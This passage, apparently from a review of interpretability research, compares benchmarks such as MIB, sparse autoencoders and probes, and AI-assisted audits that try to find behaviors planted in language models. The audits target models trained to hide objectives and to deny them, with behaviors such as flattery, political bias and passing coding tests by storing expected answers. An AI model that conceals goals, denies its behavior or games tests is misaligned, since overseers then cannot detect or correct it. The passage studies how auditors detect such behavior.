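*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network with a built-in circuit for the two-name task alongside ordinary language models. For the built-in circuit, it measures how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, and guessing scores 0.5. For the other models, it measures the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across many circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

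| Method | Built-in circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Simple gradient estimate | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Refined gradient estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of activations, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Patching every connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked the connections of the built-in circuit worse than chance, with a score of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Too few examples would normally push a score toward 0.5, so the shortage doesn't obviously explain a score this low. The method based on similarity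 found the built-in circuit fairly well but produced unfaithful circuits in the ordinary models.

The left column covers only one built-in circuit, so it can't show which method is best. The simple gradient estimate did well here but poorly on the 16 networks of Gupta and colleagues. Still, the table gives a reason to doubt that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the true circuit.

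MIB also tests methods for locating a variable inside a model, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers hypothesize that an ordinary model contains the variable, rather than building it in. On two-digit addition, every method did poorly at finding a variable for "carry the one". Mueller and colleagues concede that the model may have no such variable, so a low score can mean either that the method is bad or that the hypothesis is false.

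High scores are also ambiguous. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear transformations later did substantially better at locating variables in a competition based on MIB. But sufficiently flexible transformations can also find an algorithm in networks with random weights, so some of that improvement may come from the transformations themselves.

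### Audits for planted behavior

Tests that use planted behaviors are closer to the practical task of finding out whether a model has been hiding something. For a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to identify it. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders.

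People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent do the auditing. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behavior, then trained all of them not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run, and one correct guess was enough for the run to count as a success.

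With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has another model write many opening passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using activations. Sparse autoencoders added little overall. Tools that use the audited model's internals helped somewhat on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on average.

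Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could provide the right evidence without helping the agent. For example, one model wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers. The autoencoder returned latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. Other tools produced false leads that distracted the agent from questions it would otherwise have asked.

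The planted answers need checking as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, against criteria registered in advance. The planted behavior had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than in the original Qwen model. Seven of the 13 passed, so an auditor who finds no planted behavior in one of the other six may be right. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can also lose points for finding a real quirk that the original Llama model already had.

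### From planted to natural behavior

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, because researchers usually add it at the end with a narrow set of examples. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the training method matters. The researchers planted three harmless behaviors in models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behavior and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

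The researchers tested tools including activation steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How well each tool revealed the planted behavior varied widely with the training method, mostly in no consistent way. But behaviors were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterward, and generally much harder to detect in models that had learned from another model's outputs. The models were small and the three behaviors rather trivial, so the size of the effect could differ in larger models. Even so, a tool's success rate on planted behaviors depends partly on how the researchers planted them.

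*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model with a planted behavior should show that behavior reliably, keep its general abilities and remain natural in its reasoning and activations. Most earlier studies didn't measure whether the planted behavior had made their models unusual in other ways. According to the paper's survey, Anthropic's auditing study reported only how often the behavior appeared.

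Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behavior in existing models instead of planting it. An AI investigator read responses to real users' prompts, picked out something unexpected and edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, saying it returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the range was 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

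The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict whether particular edits would change the behavior. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviors.

This doesn't prove that those earlier successes depended on the behaviors being planted, because the task also changed. An auditor has to name a hidden behavior, and a latent for government regulation can be a useful hint. The agents here already knew the behavior and had to predict what caused it. The tools' output usually included both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behavior, output from the tool that writes descriptions included a causal link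 in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agents from intervening on the model, because an agent that could intervene could have measured the answer instead of predicting it. A fairer comparison would give the same task to agents studying planted and natural behaviors.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

The last step of the 1996 process is to act on a discovery. Whether a method is useful depends on the alternatives, so researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for the same tasks.

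Simpler methods have mostly done better on concepts that someone has already named and labeled. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoder latents were worse than logistic-regression probes at detecting concepts. In SynthSAEBench, probes trained on the activations also did better, with an average F1 of 0.974 compared with about 0.88 for the best dictionary. The gap in SynthSAEBench must come from the dictionaries or their training, because every feature there is a single direction by construction. In language models, the gap might also come from concepts that don't lie along single directions.

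A probe has an advantage because its direction is fitted to the labels, while a dictionary must already have learned a suitable one. For anyone who has the labels, that advantage is a reason to use the probe.

On steering, Mueller and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which sparse autoencoders "struggle against simple steering baselines". Google DeepMind researchers also reported negative results on practical tasks that year. In MIB, sparse autoencoder latents were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables. One such variable was the position of the correct answer in easy science questions. Interchange interventions on it in Gemma-2-2B gave the predicted result 54% of the time with latents and 63% with neurons, averaged over layers. Directions trained on the hypothesis reached 76%.

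The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when the investigator doesn't know what to look for. One of the behaviors in AuditBench was skepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the models that had learned it from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias.

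Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to illustrate what the tool can do, but other tools did better even here. Activation oracles led to 14 successes in 16 runs, and two tools that only generate text led to 15 each. The case is good evidence that a dictionary can suggest a hypothesis the investigator would have missed, but it doesn't show that a dictionary is the best tool for doing so.

The latents that Holland and colleagues found in medical records generalized better to new patients than published markers did, and no one had specified which signs the autoencoder should detect.

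### Useful findings and true mechanisms

Like the medical latents, the advice to rename the inputs of randomNum is useful even though it explains nothing about the network's internal mechanism.

A correct explanation can also be useless for a particular purpose. The explanation of how a small transformer adds by rotating around circles is among the best supported in the field, but anyone who needs the sum can calculate it directly. In AuditBench, the programming-contest latents were relevant to the hidden behavior, but the agent still failed to find that behavior.

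A claim that a method is useful doesn't need the interventions and the search for rival explanations that a claim about mechanism does. If a latent leads an auditor to suspect a behavior, and the auditor confirms it in conversation with the model, the finding about the behavior is sound even if the latent plays no part in producing it. But researchers should still compare the method with the best simple alternative on new cases, with similar effort spent on both.
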